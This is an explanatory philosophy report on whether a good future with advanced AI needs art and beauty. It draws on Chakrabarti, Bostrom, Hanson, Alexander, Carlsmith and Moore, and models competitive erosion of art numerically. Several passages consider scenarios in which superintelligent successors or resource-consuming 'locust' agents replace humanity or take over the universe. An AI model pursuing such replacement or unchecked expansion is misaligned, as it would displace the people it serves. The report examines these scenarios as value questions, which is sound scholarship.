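# Whether a good future with advanced AI needs art and beauty

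## The claim and its terms

Value theory is the part of philosophy that studies what makes things, lives and whole worlds good or bad. One claim in value theory is that beauty and art make a world better, largely for their own sake rather than for what they lead to. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made this claim newly relevant, because people can now imagine a civilisation that goes on working, building and expanding with no painters, no listeners and perhaps no humans. In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net* (2023), Kanad Chakrabarti imagines a planet or universe that holds nothing except computation "in the service of industrial production, economic optimisation, or colonisation". He assumes that such a world would not be valuable, asks what one could add to make it more valuable, and proposes art.

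Chakrabarti is an artist and writer who has been working on a doctorate in art at Goldsmiths, University of London. His essay is about what he calls the Good Successor, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that humanity could accept as its heir. Many people would object to machines replacing our species, but he suspects that their reasons would be selfish. He looks for an objection that would also move an observer with no stake in humanity, and he narrows the search to one candidate, that a world without people would probably have no art. His doctoral project, *Reasons for Persons*, starts from the intuition that humanity's worth may lie partly in "purposeless creativity", by which he means making things mostly for the enjoyment of making them. *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024) argues that making AI systems fit human values covers all human values,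 so it may cover taste as well as morals.

### The argument in steps

Chakrabarti's reasoning takes up a single paragraph of his essay. Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. A world whose computation serves only industry, economic optimisation or expansion (a production-only world, for short) has little or no value.
2. Much of what people prize about the world they prize as beauty, natural or made, and mostly for its own sake.
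3. So beauty, together with beings who appreciate it, would supply value that a production-only world lacks.

Chakrabarti assumes Premise 1, with the qualification that it holds "at least by the accumulated judgement of our civilisation". In a note, he mentions the standard example of such a world, in which a hypothetical AI called the paperclip maximiser turns everything within reach into paperclips. Most readers will grant that this would be a bad outcome. But the qualification fits poorly with the rest of the essay, because Chakrabarti wanted a reason that would count for an observer outside humanity, and human civilisation is an interested party.

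The word "mostly" in premise 2 matters too. Chakrabarti's earlier post *(Re)considering the Aesthetics of EA* (2022) is about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation. It places the reasons for valuing art on a spectrum, from treating art as a good in itself to valuing its practical benefits, such as the tourists a museum brings to a run-down district. He thought most reasons were a mixture. His example of a reason near the first end is that artworks let people in the future find a meaning in our time that the historical record alone would not give them. But this seems to value art as a means of helping those people. If much of our esteem for art is of this kind, anything else that did the same job would do as well, and premise 2 is weaker.

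A step is also missing between premises 2 and 3. To get from what people prize to the value of a world, the argument must also assume that what people prize for its own sake, at least on reflection, really is good for its own sake. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, would have seen little gap here, since he thought that to call a thing valuable is to project one's own feelings onto it. But his view creates a problem for Chakrabarti's impartial observer, because an observer without human feelings would have nothing to project.

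Chakrabarti also makes the mistake of defending art by appealing to beauty in general, including the beauty of nature. A future with forests and waterfalls, and creatures who love to look at them, would satisfy all three steps without containing any songs or pictures. The argument supports beauty of some kind, but art in particular needs a separate argument.

The most important point for the question of a good future is that step 3 is about adding value, which is a much weaker claim than being necessary. A bed, a table or a piano would each improve an empty flat, but that does not show that a good flat must have a piano. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people have thought good in themselves includes beauty and aesthetic experience, but also life, pleasure, knowledge, friendship, virtue, freedom, peace, and adventure and novelty. The argument works just as well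 with any of these in place of beauty, because a production-only world may lack nearly all of them at once. Its poverty therefore cannot show which of the missing goods matters most. Adding appreciators makes the comparison even less clear, since a being who can enjoy a painting is also conscious, and probably has pleasure and some knowledge. Chakrabarti does not claim more than he has shown here. He calls art one thing that would help, and says only that "perhaps" the lack of beauty and of anyone to appreciate it explains why a world without beings would lack worth.

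### Kinds of value

A thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it brings about. A bus ticket has only instrumental value, because it is useless once the buses stop running. An afternoon with an old friend has final value, if anything does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions about why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something "just is" good, and that thing has final value.

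Many writers use "intrinsic value" to mean value as an end. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) instead calls this "final" value and reserves "intrinsic" for value that depends on a thing's internal properties. Something can then have final value without having intrinsic value. The philosopher Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may well be good for its own sake because of its history, which an identical pen from the same workshop would not share. The distinction is useful for art because an original and a flawless forgery may be physically alike, and someone who treasures the original more need not treasure it as a means to anything.

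Christine Korsgaard, who argued for the distinction in the 1980s, used a more everyday example, a beautifully enamelled frying pan. People value it for its own sake, but only on the condition that it is useful. So a thing can have both final and instrumental value, and more of one need not mean less of the other. A cathedral, for example, is no less beautiful because it draws tourists. Chakrabarti's spectrum is therefore a little misleading.

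Aesthetic value is the value a thing has in being beautiful, sublime, elegant or otherwise rewarding to contemplate. A sunset has it, and on some accounts so do things that nobody can see or hear, such as mathematical theorems, which the philosopher Francis Hutcheson counted among the objects of taste in 1725. Artistic value is the value a work has as art, which may include skill, originality and meaning as well as beauty. A hand-stitched quilt has some artistic value that a machine-printed copy of the same pattern lacks, even if the two look equally pretty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies intention, which a sunset lacks, as a notable part of what separates art from aesthetics in general.

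The best-known argument for separating art from beauty comes from the critic and philosopher Arthur Danto. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* look more or less like the cartons used to ship soap pads to supermarkets, and Marcel Duchamp exhibited a urinal that looked like any other. Danto reasoned that if two things look the same and one is beautiful, the other must be beautiful too, so whatever makes only one of them an artwork must be something other than how they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) accepts the examples but resists part of the conclusion. It holds that judging a thing aesthetically requires first grasping what it is, and grasping what *Brillo Boxes* is takes some knowledge of art history. On this account, aesthetic value can depend on much more than looks, which makes it hard to distinguish exactly from artistic value, though the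 broad difference is clear enough for most purposes.

Appreciation is awareness of a thing's aesthetic qualities together with a fitting emotional response to them. A passer-by who stops for a busker because the song is sad and lovely, and who feels its sadness, is appreciating it, while someone who has only read that the song is sad is not. Some strong feelings are not fitting responses. George Dickie, a philosopher of art, described a man at a performance of *Othello* who grows more and more suspicious of his own wife. His jealousy is a response to his marriage, not to the play. A fitting response can also be unpleasant, since Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* can horrify a reader who appreciates it fully.

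Welfarism is the view that a world is good or bad only through how well the lives in it go for those who live them. A welfarist thinks that a park makes a town better by what it does for the people and animals that use it, and that a walled garden which no creature ever enters adds nothing. A welfarist may still believe that music and painting belong at the centre of a good life, but not that they make the world better apart from anyone's life. Welfarism also ties what is good to what is good for someone, which many philosophers keep separate. If John is a villain, his health is good for him, but one may still doubt that it is good that he has it.

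### What carries the value

If a future with beauty is better than one without, the extra value could lie in beautiful objects, in the experience of them, or in the two together. Which of these it is makes a great difference to what a future would have to contain. Frankena's list has separate entries for the beauty of contemplated objects and for aesthetic experience. Chakrabarti mentions the absence of "any aesthetic objects" together with the absence of anyone to appreciate them, without choosing between the two.

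If the value of beauty lies in the beautiful object itself, then a canyon or a cathedral makes the world better just by existing. A production-only world with no minds in it could have value if its factories were beautiful enough. The philosopher G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped much of this debate, at one stage argued for something close to this, using a thought experiment about a beautiful world that nobody sees.

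If the experience of beauty carries the value, a cathedral contributes none until someone experiences it. This fits aesthetic hedonism, the most popular theory of what makes aesthetic value a value, which holds that beautiful things are valuable because they please. Monroe Beardsley, one of its main defenders, identified an object's aesthetic value with its capacity to gratify people "when correctly and completely experienced". The standard objection is that a drug might produce the same experience without the artwork, and would then be just as valuable. Hedonists usually reply that a painting is part of what makes the experience of it what it is, so no drug could supply that experience. Their opponents hold that things please us because they have aesthetic value, but they need not treat the object as the carrier. They can think that a picture's merit doesn't depend on anyone's pleasure and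 still doubt that the picture improves the world while it is sealed in a vault.

Moore's example of the third possibility has lasted longest. He thought that consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, although the object and bare consciousness each have little or none on their own. He called such a case an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values its parts would have separately. To use invented figures, the object might be worth 1, bare consciousness 1, and consciousness of the object 50. On this view, a good future needs minds that are aware of beauty that really exists. A future with galleries but no visitors would fall short, and so would one in which people spent their lives in drugged dreams of galleries.

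Philosophers also dispute whether value belongs to things, facts or states of affairs. W. D. Ross held that only facts could have value. On his view, the value would belong to the fact that someone enjoys the canyon, not to the canyon itself. This report doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the three candidates differ over what must exist for the value to be present, whichever category it belongs to.

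### Four meanings of "necessary"

A person who calls beauty necessary to a good future may mean any of four things, all of which concern how good the future is. Whether art also helps a civilisation survive, for example by binding people together, is a separate question about its instrumental value.

| Sense | What it amounts to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory | Of two futures otherwise alike, the one with aesthetic value is better. | Weak |
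| Threshold | No future without aesthetic value has positive value overall. | Strong |
| Ceiling | A future without aesthetic value may be good, but it is nowhere near the best possible. | Intermediate |
| No-substitute | Take the aesthetic value out of a future and add any amount of other goods, and the result is still worse than what one started with. | Strong |

The contributory sense is hardly what people ordinarily mean by necessity. The piano counts as necessary in this sense if it makes the flat better, and so would any other good. Chakrabarti's three steps, as they stand, could establish necessity only in this sense.

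The claim is much stronger in the threshold sense. It implies that a civilisation of healthy, learned and affectionate people with no beauty in their lives would be worth nothing, or less than nothing. Anyone who accepts this must also accept the claim in the ceiling sense, provided that the best possible future is very good, because a future worth nothing or less would fall far short of it. But someone can accept the claim only in the ceiling sense, and think that such a civilisation would be good even though it fell far short of what was possible.

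Philosophers have defended claims like the no-substitute sense about other goods. Ross thought that any amount of virtue is better than any amount of pleasure, and John Stuart Mill is the most famous philosopher to rank some goods above others in this way. The version in the table is weaker than Ross's claim. It requires that nothing else can make up for the loss of art and beauty, but not that one doodle outweigh the health of millions. It also does not imply the threshold sense. A keen gardener may feel that no number of spare bedrooms would make up for having no garden, and still admit that the house is a decent place to live.

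What carries the value affects all four tests. If only experience carries it, a world without minds fails every one. But that world also lacks pleasure, friendship and knowledge, so its failure would not be evidence that it needed beauty in particular.

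## A world of production without art

Chakrabarti's production-only world closely resembles one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described nearly twenty years earlier. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) criticises what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has led to minds, language and reason and so will probably go on leading to good things. One problem is that only planets where evolution went well have observers, so our own past is poor evidence of how likely progress was. Another is that even a reliable trend can stop. Bostrom thinks life could go on becoming more complex and more intelligent while everything people value disappears. He doesn't predict this, but he sees no strong reason to rule it out.

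### The outsourcers and the drudges

Bostrom's story of the mindless outsourcers begins with uploading, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. An upload can copy itself at will. Once engineers learn to separate one mental ability from the rest, an upload can also rent abilities instead of having them. It first hands arithmetic to a service that does it more cheaply, then hires a language service to put its thoughts into words, and finally leaves its personal decisions to a service that reads its goals and manages its money. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, get less done, and the others eventually crowd them out.

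Only single modules or vast colonies of them might remain, with nothing like a human mind among them. Bostrom compares them to companies and nation states, which contain conscious people but, as most of us suppose, are not conscious themselves. Such a world could be far richer and more intelligent than ours and still be what he calls "an uninhabited society". He allows that the most efficient arrangement might turn out to be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind, which would prevent this outcome, but he doesn't think anyone should count on that.

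In the other story, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but spend their whole lives on drab, repetitive labour that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom lists fourteen things that people enjoy for their own sake and that arguably give human life much of its meaning, including humour, love, art, dancing, literature, friendship, parenting and sport. A taste for such things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help our descendants.

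Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which contains the best-known image of such a future. He pictures a society of economic miracles that nobody is there to enjoy, "A Disneyland with no children". The image fits the outsourcers better than the drudges, because the park lacks visitors but may still have splendid rides.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, quotes this passage and makes art much more central to the argument. He was "pretty sure" that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another would remove everything that is not as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. Editing matters because an employer today has to find a clerk with no interest in music, whereas an employer of digital minds could make one and copy it a million times. Alexander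 thought that many possible futures lead to this point, although he considered it more likely that a single power would take control first.

### How competition would remove art

Nobody in these stories has to dislike art. The argument needs only a few ordinary assumptions:

1. Some agents spend part of their income on things that bring in no income, such as concerts, and others spend less or nothing.
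2. Whatever an agent doesn't spend in this way, it can invest in more machines, more land or more copies of itself.
3. So the agents who spend less on concerts grow a little faster.
4. Their copies and heirs mostly share their habits, so the difference in growth continues.
5. Over a long enough time, nearly everything belongs to agents who spend nothing on concerts.

For an example with numbers, suppose that two groups start with equal wealth and that both earn a return of 10% each period. The Investors put all of it back into growth. The Patrons spend 1% of their returns on art, so they grow by 9.9%. If each group begins with 100 coins, the Investors have 110 after one period and the Patrons have 109.90, which hardly seems worth worrying about. But after *n* periods the Patrons have (1.099/1.10)ⁿ times as much as the Investors, and this number keeps shrinking:

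| Periods | Patrons' share of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 1% |

The Patrons' share of total wealth falls, but their own wealth doubles about every seven periods throughout, so they have more to spend on art at the end than at any time before.

If a period is a year, a thousand periods is roughly the time since the Norman Conquest. Digital minds might need less time. The economist Robin Hanson has forecast that an economy of "ems", his word for emulated human minds, would double every month. He defends this estimate in *Caplan Debate Status*. At that speed, a thousand periods would pass in under twelve years.

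According to Bostrom, people don't see this happening around them because human beings are badly adapted to present conditions. Anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs, and hardly anyone does so for that reason. Children also take about 15 years to mature. For both reasons, the world economy has long grown faster than the population, which leaves most people with something to spare. Uploads could copy themselves in moments, and their numbers might double in days. Unless something limited the copying, their income per head would fall until they could barely afford to exist. Alexander, in a passage Hanson quotes, calls the present "the dream time", when "weird things like art and science and philosophy and love can flourish".

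The arithmetic is correct, but growth can't continue for as long as the table suggests. Growth of 10% over 5,000 periods would multiply the economy by about 10²⁰⁷, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if the economy somehow grew by a factor of 10⁸⁰, that would take only about 1,930 periods, and the Patrons would still hold about 15% of it at the end. So a group that spends a little on art might keep a substantial share, but one that spent a tenth of its returns on art would by then hold about two parts in a hundred million.

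When growth stops, the outcome depends on whether agents respect property. If everyone does, the Patrons keep their 15% and can use it to build opera houses. If not, they face rivals with nearly six times their resources. These outcomes match two senses in which Bostrom says agents can be outcompeted. Agents who care about worthwhile activities, which he calls eudaemonic agents, might live on forever in undiminished numbers but with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth, or they might lose everything and die out.

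Bostrom calls even the milder outcome a disaster, because the others would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. He is right that the loss is enormous compared with what might have been. But a future in which the Patrons hold 1% of an economy vastly larger than ours contains far more art than the present world does. The arithmetic alone makes art a small part of that world, and only extinction, theft or a change of heart among the Patrons would eliminate art entirely.

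### Art as a costly signal

Activities that look useless can still benefit those who do them. A peacock's tail is heavy and conspicuous, and only a fit bird can survive with one, which is why peahens find it attractive. Biologists call this a costly signal, a display that is hard to fake because it takes so much to produce. People may write poems and throw parties for similar reasons. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)*, Hanson describes art as roughly "impressive things that are hard to do" and that have little other purpose. If he is right, the Patrons' 1% may not be a waste. A group whose concerts persuade others to trade with it could earn back more than the concerts cost. The Patrons would only need to raise their return from 10% to a little over 10.1% to keep up.

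Bostrom takes this hope seriously but gives reasons to doubt it. Displays in nature often serve to attract a mate, which minds that reproduce by copying would not need to do. Advanced minds could also find ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. Banks already assess loan applicants by their account statements and ownership certificates and pay little attention to a Rolex. In future, an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities.

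He still doubts that the signals would be valuable, because a signal can use up a lot of resources without being any good. At potlatch ceremonies, the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth as their chiefs competed for standing, and we need not think the destruction was valuable in itself. Future minds might keep signalling but produce something more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

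The point about auditors is the most damaging, particularly for anyone who accepts Hanson's description of art. If piano recitals survive only because they prove that the pianist is clever and diligent, a cheap and reliable test of those qualities would end recitals. Auditors would find other qualities harder to certify. Perhaps the only good evidence that someone can write an original novel is an original novel. But competition would then preserve novels only as long as that kind of originality was worth paying for.

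### Hanson's defence of the drudges

Alexander's review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book of forecasts about emulated minds, objected that employers would soon drug and edit these minds until they thought of nothing but work, leaving them "cogs". Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replies that this underestimates how useful our apparently useless habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People whose minds wander neglect the task at hand but may notice a problem that nobody was looking for. Love and sex help people form and keep the relationships their careers depend on. All these traits spread because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects that it would make more sense to repair and reuse them than to start from scratch. He adds that many of the people we most admire are workaholics, including Alexander.

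This is a good argument against the idea that the best worker is a mind with everything but work cut out of it, but it gives much less reason to expect art to survive. A worker who needs a break can nap instead of turning to art, and if music does help people to concentrate, competing companies would keep only the music that helps most. One of Hanson's readers also pointed out that a company needs to improve only one em, because its copies can then take over a whole industry. An em that did the same job with 10% less computing power would be worth a fortune, so companies would search hard for things to remove.

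Hanson limits the defence to the early part of the em era and says he offers no long-term assurances. In *dreamtime drift* he again says he expects our distant descendants to live closer to subsistence than we do and to behave more adaptively. He therefore agrees with Alexander more than the tone of their exchange suggests. They disagree more sharply about how bad the result would be.

Hanson compares people appalled by such a future to parents thinking of disowning a child. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes the comparison. Foragers often despised the life of farmers, and farmers often despised the life of industry, and each might have rejected their descendants if they had foreseen them. Hanson advises us to find out what these future people would enjoy and take pride in before we reject them, though he accepts that some of us may still want to reject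 them. In *the past and future of good and evil*, he calls the fear that competition will destroy our shared values the "forager view".

Calling a fear ancient doesn't show that it is wrong. The advice is more helpful. An em accountant might delight in a beautifully arranged ledger, and an observer who saw only columns of figures would wrongly conclude that its life had nothing aesthetic in it. But that em's life would contain beauty and appreciation, so a world of such ems would contain both too.

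### Whether competition could produce something like art

Others have argued that competition itself creates much of what we value. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean without one species replacing all the others. When a species becomes common, its rivals gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks and variety persists. Millidge thinks human values came from the same process. Affection helps animals that need allies, and play and curiosity are ways of exploring. A society of competing AI systems might therefore develop similar drives.

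His conditions are that the agents have roughly equal power, dealings that can benefit both sides, a good memory for who cheated, and limited computing power. The last condition matters because agents that could always work out when stealing would benefit them would have no use for a rule such as "do not steal", which is a useful shortcut for agents that can't.

Play is the nearest thing to art on Millidge's list. A bored machine might try out patterns of sound, but competition would favour such exploration only as far as it was useful. One commenter on the talk raised a more serious worry, that the machines might show something like trust and play without experiencing anything. He observed that companies have reputations and make agreements, and said that a world containing only companies would be "a dead one".

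### Saving up for art

Another reply is that spending on art does slow growth, so the Patrons should wait. If they still love art as much as ever but spend nothing on it for 1,000 periods, they grow exactly as fast as the Investors and keep half of all wealth. They end up with about two and a half times as much as if they had bought concert tickets all along, and can then go to as many concerts as they like. Waiting seems especially sensible if growth has to end sometime. Once every nearby star and planet is in use, there is little left to invest in, so even the most ambitious agent has little reason not to spend on enjoyment.

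In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses a general version of this idea called the strategy-stealing assumption, which he credits to Paul Christiano. It holds roughly that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. Someone who loves humanity and a paperclip maximiser would gather resources in the same way, and would differ only in how they finally used them.

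Carlsmith lists beauty and leisure among the things that extreme competition might erode, and he distinguishes two ways this could happen. The first is like an arms race, where every side would prefer a smaller arsenal and so would gain from an agreement to stop. He is fairly hopeful that advanced civilisations would reach such agreements. The second is that good values might themselves be a competitive disadvantage, in which case there may be no agreement to reach.

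His main example is agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls them locusts, a name he later regretted. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% sooner. Patrons could not copy that strategy, because they need some of the galaxy left for the opera houses. They also could not bargain with the locusts, because the locusts are already doing what they most want to do.

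How much this matters depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space. One commenter put the chance that defence is easier at about 80%, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. Carlsmith distrusts confidence about space warfare, but he admits that locusts are "a little cheat-sy" as an example, because he could pick the most awkward opponent possible.

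Waiting also works only if the Patrons still care about art after a thousand periods without any. People who put off painting until they retire do not always take it up, and here the delay might last for many generations of copies. Bostrom points out that a population keeps its values only if its members never change their minds, or if they pass those values on undiluted. Carlsmith notes a steady pressure to start valuing growth for its own sake, since agents who do so may compete better. Storing a love of music in a digital mind might take very few resources, but the Patrons' whole difficulty came from a tiny use of resources repeated many times.

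### Subsidies and a single power

If competition would remove the things we value, Bostrom sees only two ways to prevent it. The first is to try to stop purely competitive agents from ever arising. He thinks this is hopeless as a main plan, because minds change as they learn, and because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply. A society that prevented all such changes would have to stay static and allow no experiments.

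The better way is to change incentives, which a government could do by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that live worthwhile lives. In the example, if 0.5% of the Investors' returns went to the Patrons, both groups would initially grow at 9.95%, so the subsidy can be small if spending on art slows growth only slightly.

Bostrom argues that art might need subsidies even though art lovers could pay for it themselves. More productive agents might become strong enough to rob them or to influence the laws in their own favour. The art lovers' values might drift. And if a million people wanted lives with art to continue into the far future, each might leave it to the others to pay, as often happens with lighthouses and clean air.

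A subsidy also weakens whoever pays it. A country that taxed its factories to support its poets would grow more slowly than a neighbour with no such tax, so the same contest would begin again between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could succeed. It might be a democratic world government, or just a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. He warns that it could also become a permanent tyranny. Carlsmith is frightened by the same trade-off, but thinks the best futures would need a good deal of control over competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

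### Worlds A to E

All this concerns whether art is likely to disappear. It doesn't tell us how bad the disappearance would be. Bostrom makes a similar point himself when he says that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved its fitness without making anything better. To find out what art contributes to the value of a future, we need futures that differ in art and in as little else as possible. These five will do:

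| World | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A | Industrial production, no conscious beings and nothing beautiful |
| B | The same production, still with no conscious beings, but beautiful |
| C | Conscious drudges, with nothing aesthetic in their lives |
| D | Flourishing minds with health, knowledge, pleasure and friendship, but nothing aesthetic |
| E | The same as D, with beauty and people who appreciate it |

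Comparing A with B isolates beauty. In effect, it applies to a whole economy Moore's isolation test, in which one judges a thing's final value by imagining it existing alone. For a fair test, A has to be drab throughout, because a lifeless industrial world could easily be beautiful by accident. It would still have any nebulae the machines hadn't used up. Alexander imagines an economy of tiny machines in which patterns like mandalas or snowflakes appear and dissolve without any machine intending them. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that whatever works well is beautiful, as a gazelle is, but he finds missiles not very beautiful and factories only "okay". B also has to contain no machines that can appreciate its beauty, and people dispute whether any machine could.

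Neither C nor D has any art, but they differ in welfare and in goods such as friendship and knowledge. So if D is far better than C, as nearly everyone will think, most of the horror of endless drudgery must come from something other than the lack of art. C might even be worse than A, if the drudges suffer. Alexander, in the review that Hanson quotes, saw "almost no interesting difference" between a world of fully edited workers and an economy with no people in it, so a world can have conscious minds and still seem empty to a thoughtful observer.

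The comparison of D with E matters most for the claim that art makes a future better, because it isolates beauty together with its appreciation. But the people in E get pleasure from their songs and gardens, so E may be better only because they are happier. To find out whether beauty adds anything beyond that pleasure, we would have to give the people in D an equal amount of some other pleasure, such as longer holidays.

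Considering world D on its own tests whether aesthetic value is necessary in the threshold sense. If D is a good world, beauty is not necessary in that sense, even if E is much better.

World A is the world of Bostrom's outsourcers, in which nobody is conscious. If every factory there played Schubert day and night, Bostrom's objection would be just as strong, because nobody would hear the music. His objection would disappear if the world were instead full of conscious beings who were healthy, curious and fond of one another, even if it had no art. He objects to the lack of anyone whose welfare matters, and calls the wealth useless because "there would be nobody there to benefit from it". The absence of consciousness explains his whole verdict, both here and in the case of the Disneyland with no children, so neither scenario by itself supports any claim about art.

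His all-work-and-no-fun scenario, World C, comes a little closer. Its drudges have lost art, dancing and literature, but they have also lost friendship, love, games and good food, so we can't tell how much of the harm comes from the missing art. Chakrabarti's argument had the same problem, since it goes from something like World A to something like World E.

Neither Bostrom nor Alexander describes a World D, and it is harder to imagine than it first appears, because it lacks all aesthetic experience and not only art. A mathematician in D can prove a theorem but can't find the proof elegant. Two friends can walk by the sea and enjoy the exercise and the conversation, but neither takes any pleasure in the view. We also have to suppose that people in D don't miss beauty, since otherwise their frustration would make D worse for a reason separate from the value of beauty itself. Many people will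 feel that such lives lack something important, but it is difficult to believe that D is worth no more than A, because the friends are still fond of each other and the theorem is still true and worth knowing.

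## Beauty that nobody perceives

World A is a drab industrial economy with no conscious beings in it, and World B is the same economy but beautiful. Anyone who thinks B is better has to say that its beauty is valuable for its own sake, even though nobody perceives it. They also have to reject welfarism, since B contains no lives for the beauty to improve. This is the strongest claim anyone could make for beauty, and G. E. Moore held it for a few years.

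### Moore's two worlds

Moore was replying to Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian who had taught him at Cambridge. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick found that, apart from the qualities of human beings, nothing people commonly judge to be good seemed good without any relation to consciousness. Although people call a landscape good because it is beautiful, he thought no one would consider it rational to aim at producing "beauty in external nature, apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings".

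Sidgwick anticipated two objections. The first is that people who call beauty objective seem to disagree with him, but he thought they usually mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from any mind. The second is that a potter, for example, may spend his life making beautiful bowls without thinking about who will look at them. Sidgwick accepted this, but he held that such things are worth making only because someone might look at them.

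In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore quotes this passage and answers that he does consider it rational. He asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, trees, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or recoil from the second. Moore cannot help thinking that it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we should produce it rather than the other if we could.

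He admitted that nobody is likely to face this choice, because our actions nearly always affect conscious beings. He thought some of those effects always matter more than beauty that nobody perceives, so pursuing such beauty for its own sake should come second. But if nothing better were possible, we would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful. On this view, engineers who knew that World A would never contain a mind would still have a duty to make it beautiful.

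The thought experiment is a version of Moore's isolation test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that we imagine a thing alone to remove everything it might affect or be related to, so that any remaining value must belong to the thing itself. Moore's two worlds contain nobody for the beauty to affect, but he compares them with each other instead of imagining one thing alone, which changes what the thought experiment can prove.

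### What the argument needs

Moore's reasoning has five steps:

1. It is better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one, although nobody can ever perceive either.
2. The difference cannot lie in anyone's experience, because nobody has any.
3. So the beauty of the one world, or the ugliness of the other, matters in itself.
4. So Sidgwick was wrong to think that nothing matters except in relation to consciousness.
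5. Beauty keeps its value when people are present, so it also adds something to a world with people in it.

The word "or" in step 3 is a problem for step 5. Suppose that the beautiful world is worth 0 and the ugly one is worth −10. Moore would then be right to prefer the beautiful world, but only because it avoids ugliness, and beauty would add no value to any world. Similarly, a street without a pneumatic drill is better than a street with one, but we don't count the absence of a drill as a good in itself. If only ugliness matters, B is no better than A, because A is drab rather than ugly.

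So even if every reader accepts step 1, the argument could refute Sidgwick without showing that beauty is good. Comparing the beautiful world with a neutral one would avoid this problem, but step 1 would then be much less obvious.

### Leaving the observer out

It is hard to imagine a sunset without imagining how it looks from somewhere. Readers who picture Moore's mountains imagine looking at them and enjoy the view, and they feel slightly sick when they picture the filth. They prefer the beautiful world, but they may only be comparing two experiences of their own.

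This makes the verdict on Moore's case less reliable, but it does not make the case incoherent. I can imagine that a house is empty even if I picture the hallway as I would see it from the doormat. A fairer test would leave out the pictures. Suppose that a clerk has to choose between two uninhabitable planets, knowing only that one of them is beautiful. Most clerks would probably choose the beautiful one, but I doubt that many would give up even a small benefit to themselves for it.

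Experiencing beauty may also lead us to treat beautiful things as though they could feel, as Doran argues in *Aesthetic Animism*. He randomly assigned 302 people in the United States to look at beautiful plants, such as dahlias and peonies, or ugly ones, such as pitcher plants. Each person picked the most beautiful or the ugliest of five, concentrated on its beauty or ugliness, and rated the experience on 21 scales. Doran then told them that locusts had eaten the plant soon after it was photographed, and asked how much pain it would have felt.

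People who judged their plant more beautiful tended to report more of a state that Doran calls ecstasy, which includes tenderness, inspiration and a sense of unity with the plant. People who reported more ecstasy also attributed more pain to the plant. Doran estimated that beauty raised pain ratings by 0.86 points through ecstasy (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.35). Merely finding the plant pleasant had no such effect. The relationships between judged beauty, ecstasy and attributed pain are correlations between people's own answers, and Doran acknowledges that seeing the plant as sentient might cause people to feel moved by it, rather than the reverse.

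If Doran is right, Moore's readers may want the beautiful world to exist partly because they half believe that it has feelings. But Doran tested only plants, though he suspects that landscapes would have the same effect. Moore's world consists mostly of rock, water and stars, so for now Doran's result gives us good reason to distrust our feelings about an unseen forest, but less reason to distrust those about an unseen nebula.

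### Filth and gravel

Moore's choice of ugly world makes his case look stronger than it is. Filth carries disease, and disgust helps keep us away from it. Nobody could catch anything in Moore's world, but disgust does not go away when we know something is harmless. The psychologist Paul Rozin found in the 1980s that people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, even though they knew it was fudge.

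Suppose we replace the heap of filth with an endless plain of clean grey gravel. Some people will still prefer the mountains, but I expect the preference to be much weaker. The lost strength came from either disgust or the badness of ugliness, and neither shows that beauty is good. The comparison between A and B resembles the one with the gravel, so Moore's original example makes B seem more clearly better than it is.

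### Whether unseen beauty exists at all

Many philosophers since Shaftesbury and Kant have understood beauty as a disposition to please people who contemplate a thing for its own sake. On these accounts, beauty depends on responses, so it is unclear whether a world without anyone to respond could be beautiful.

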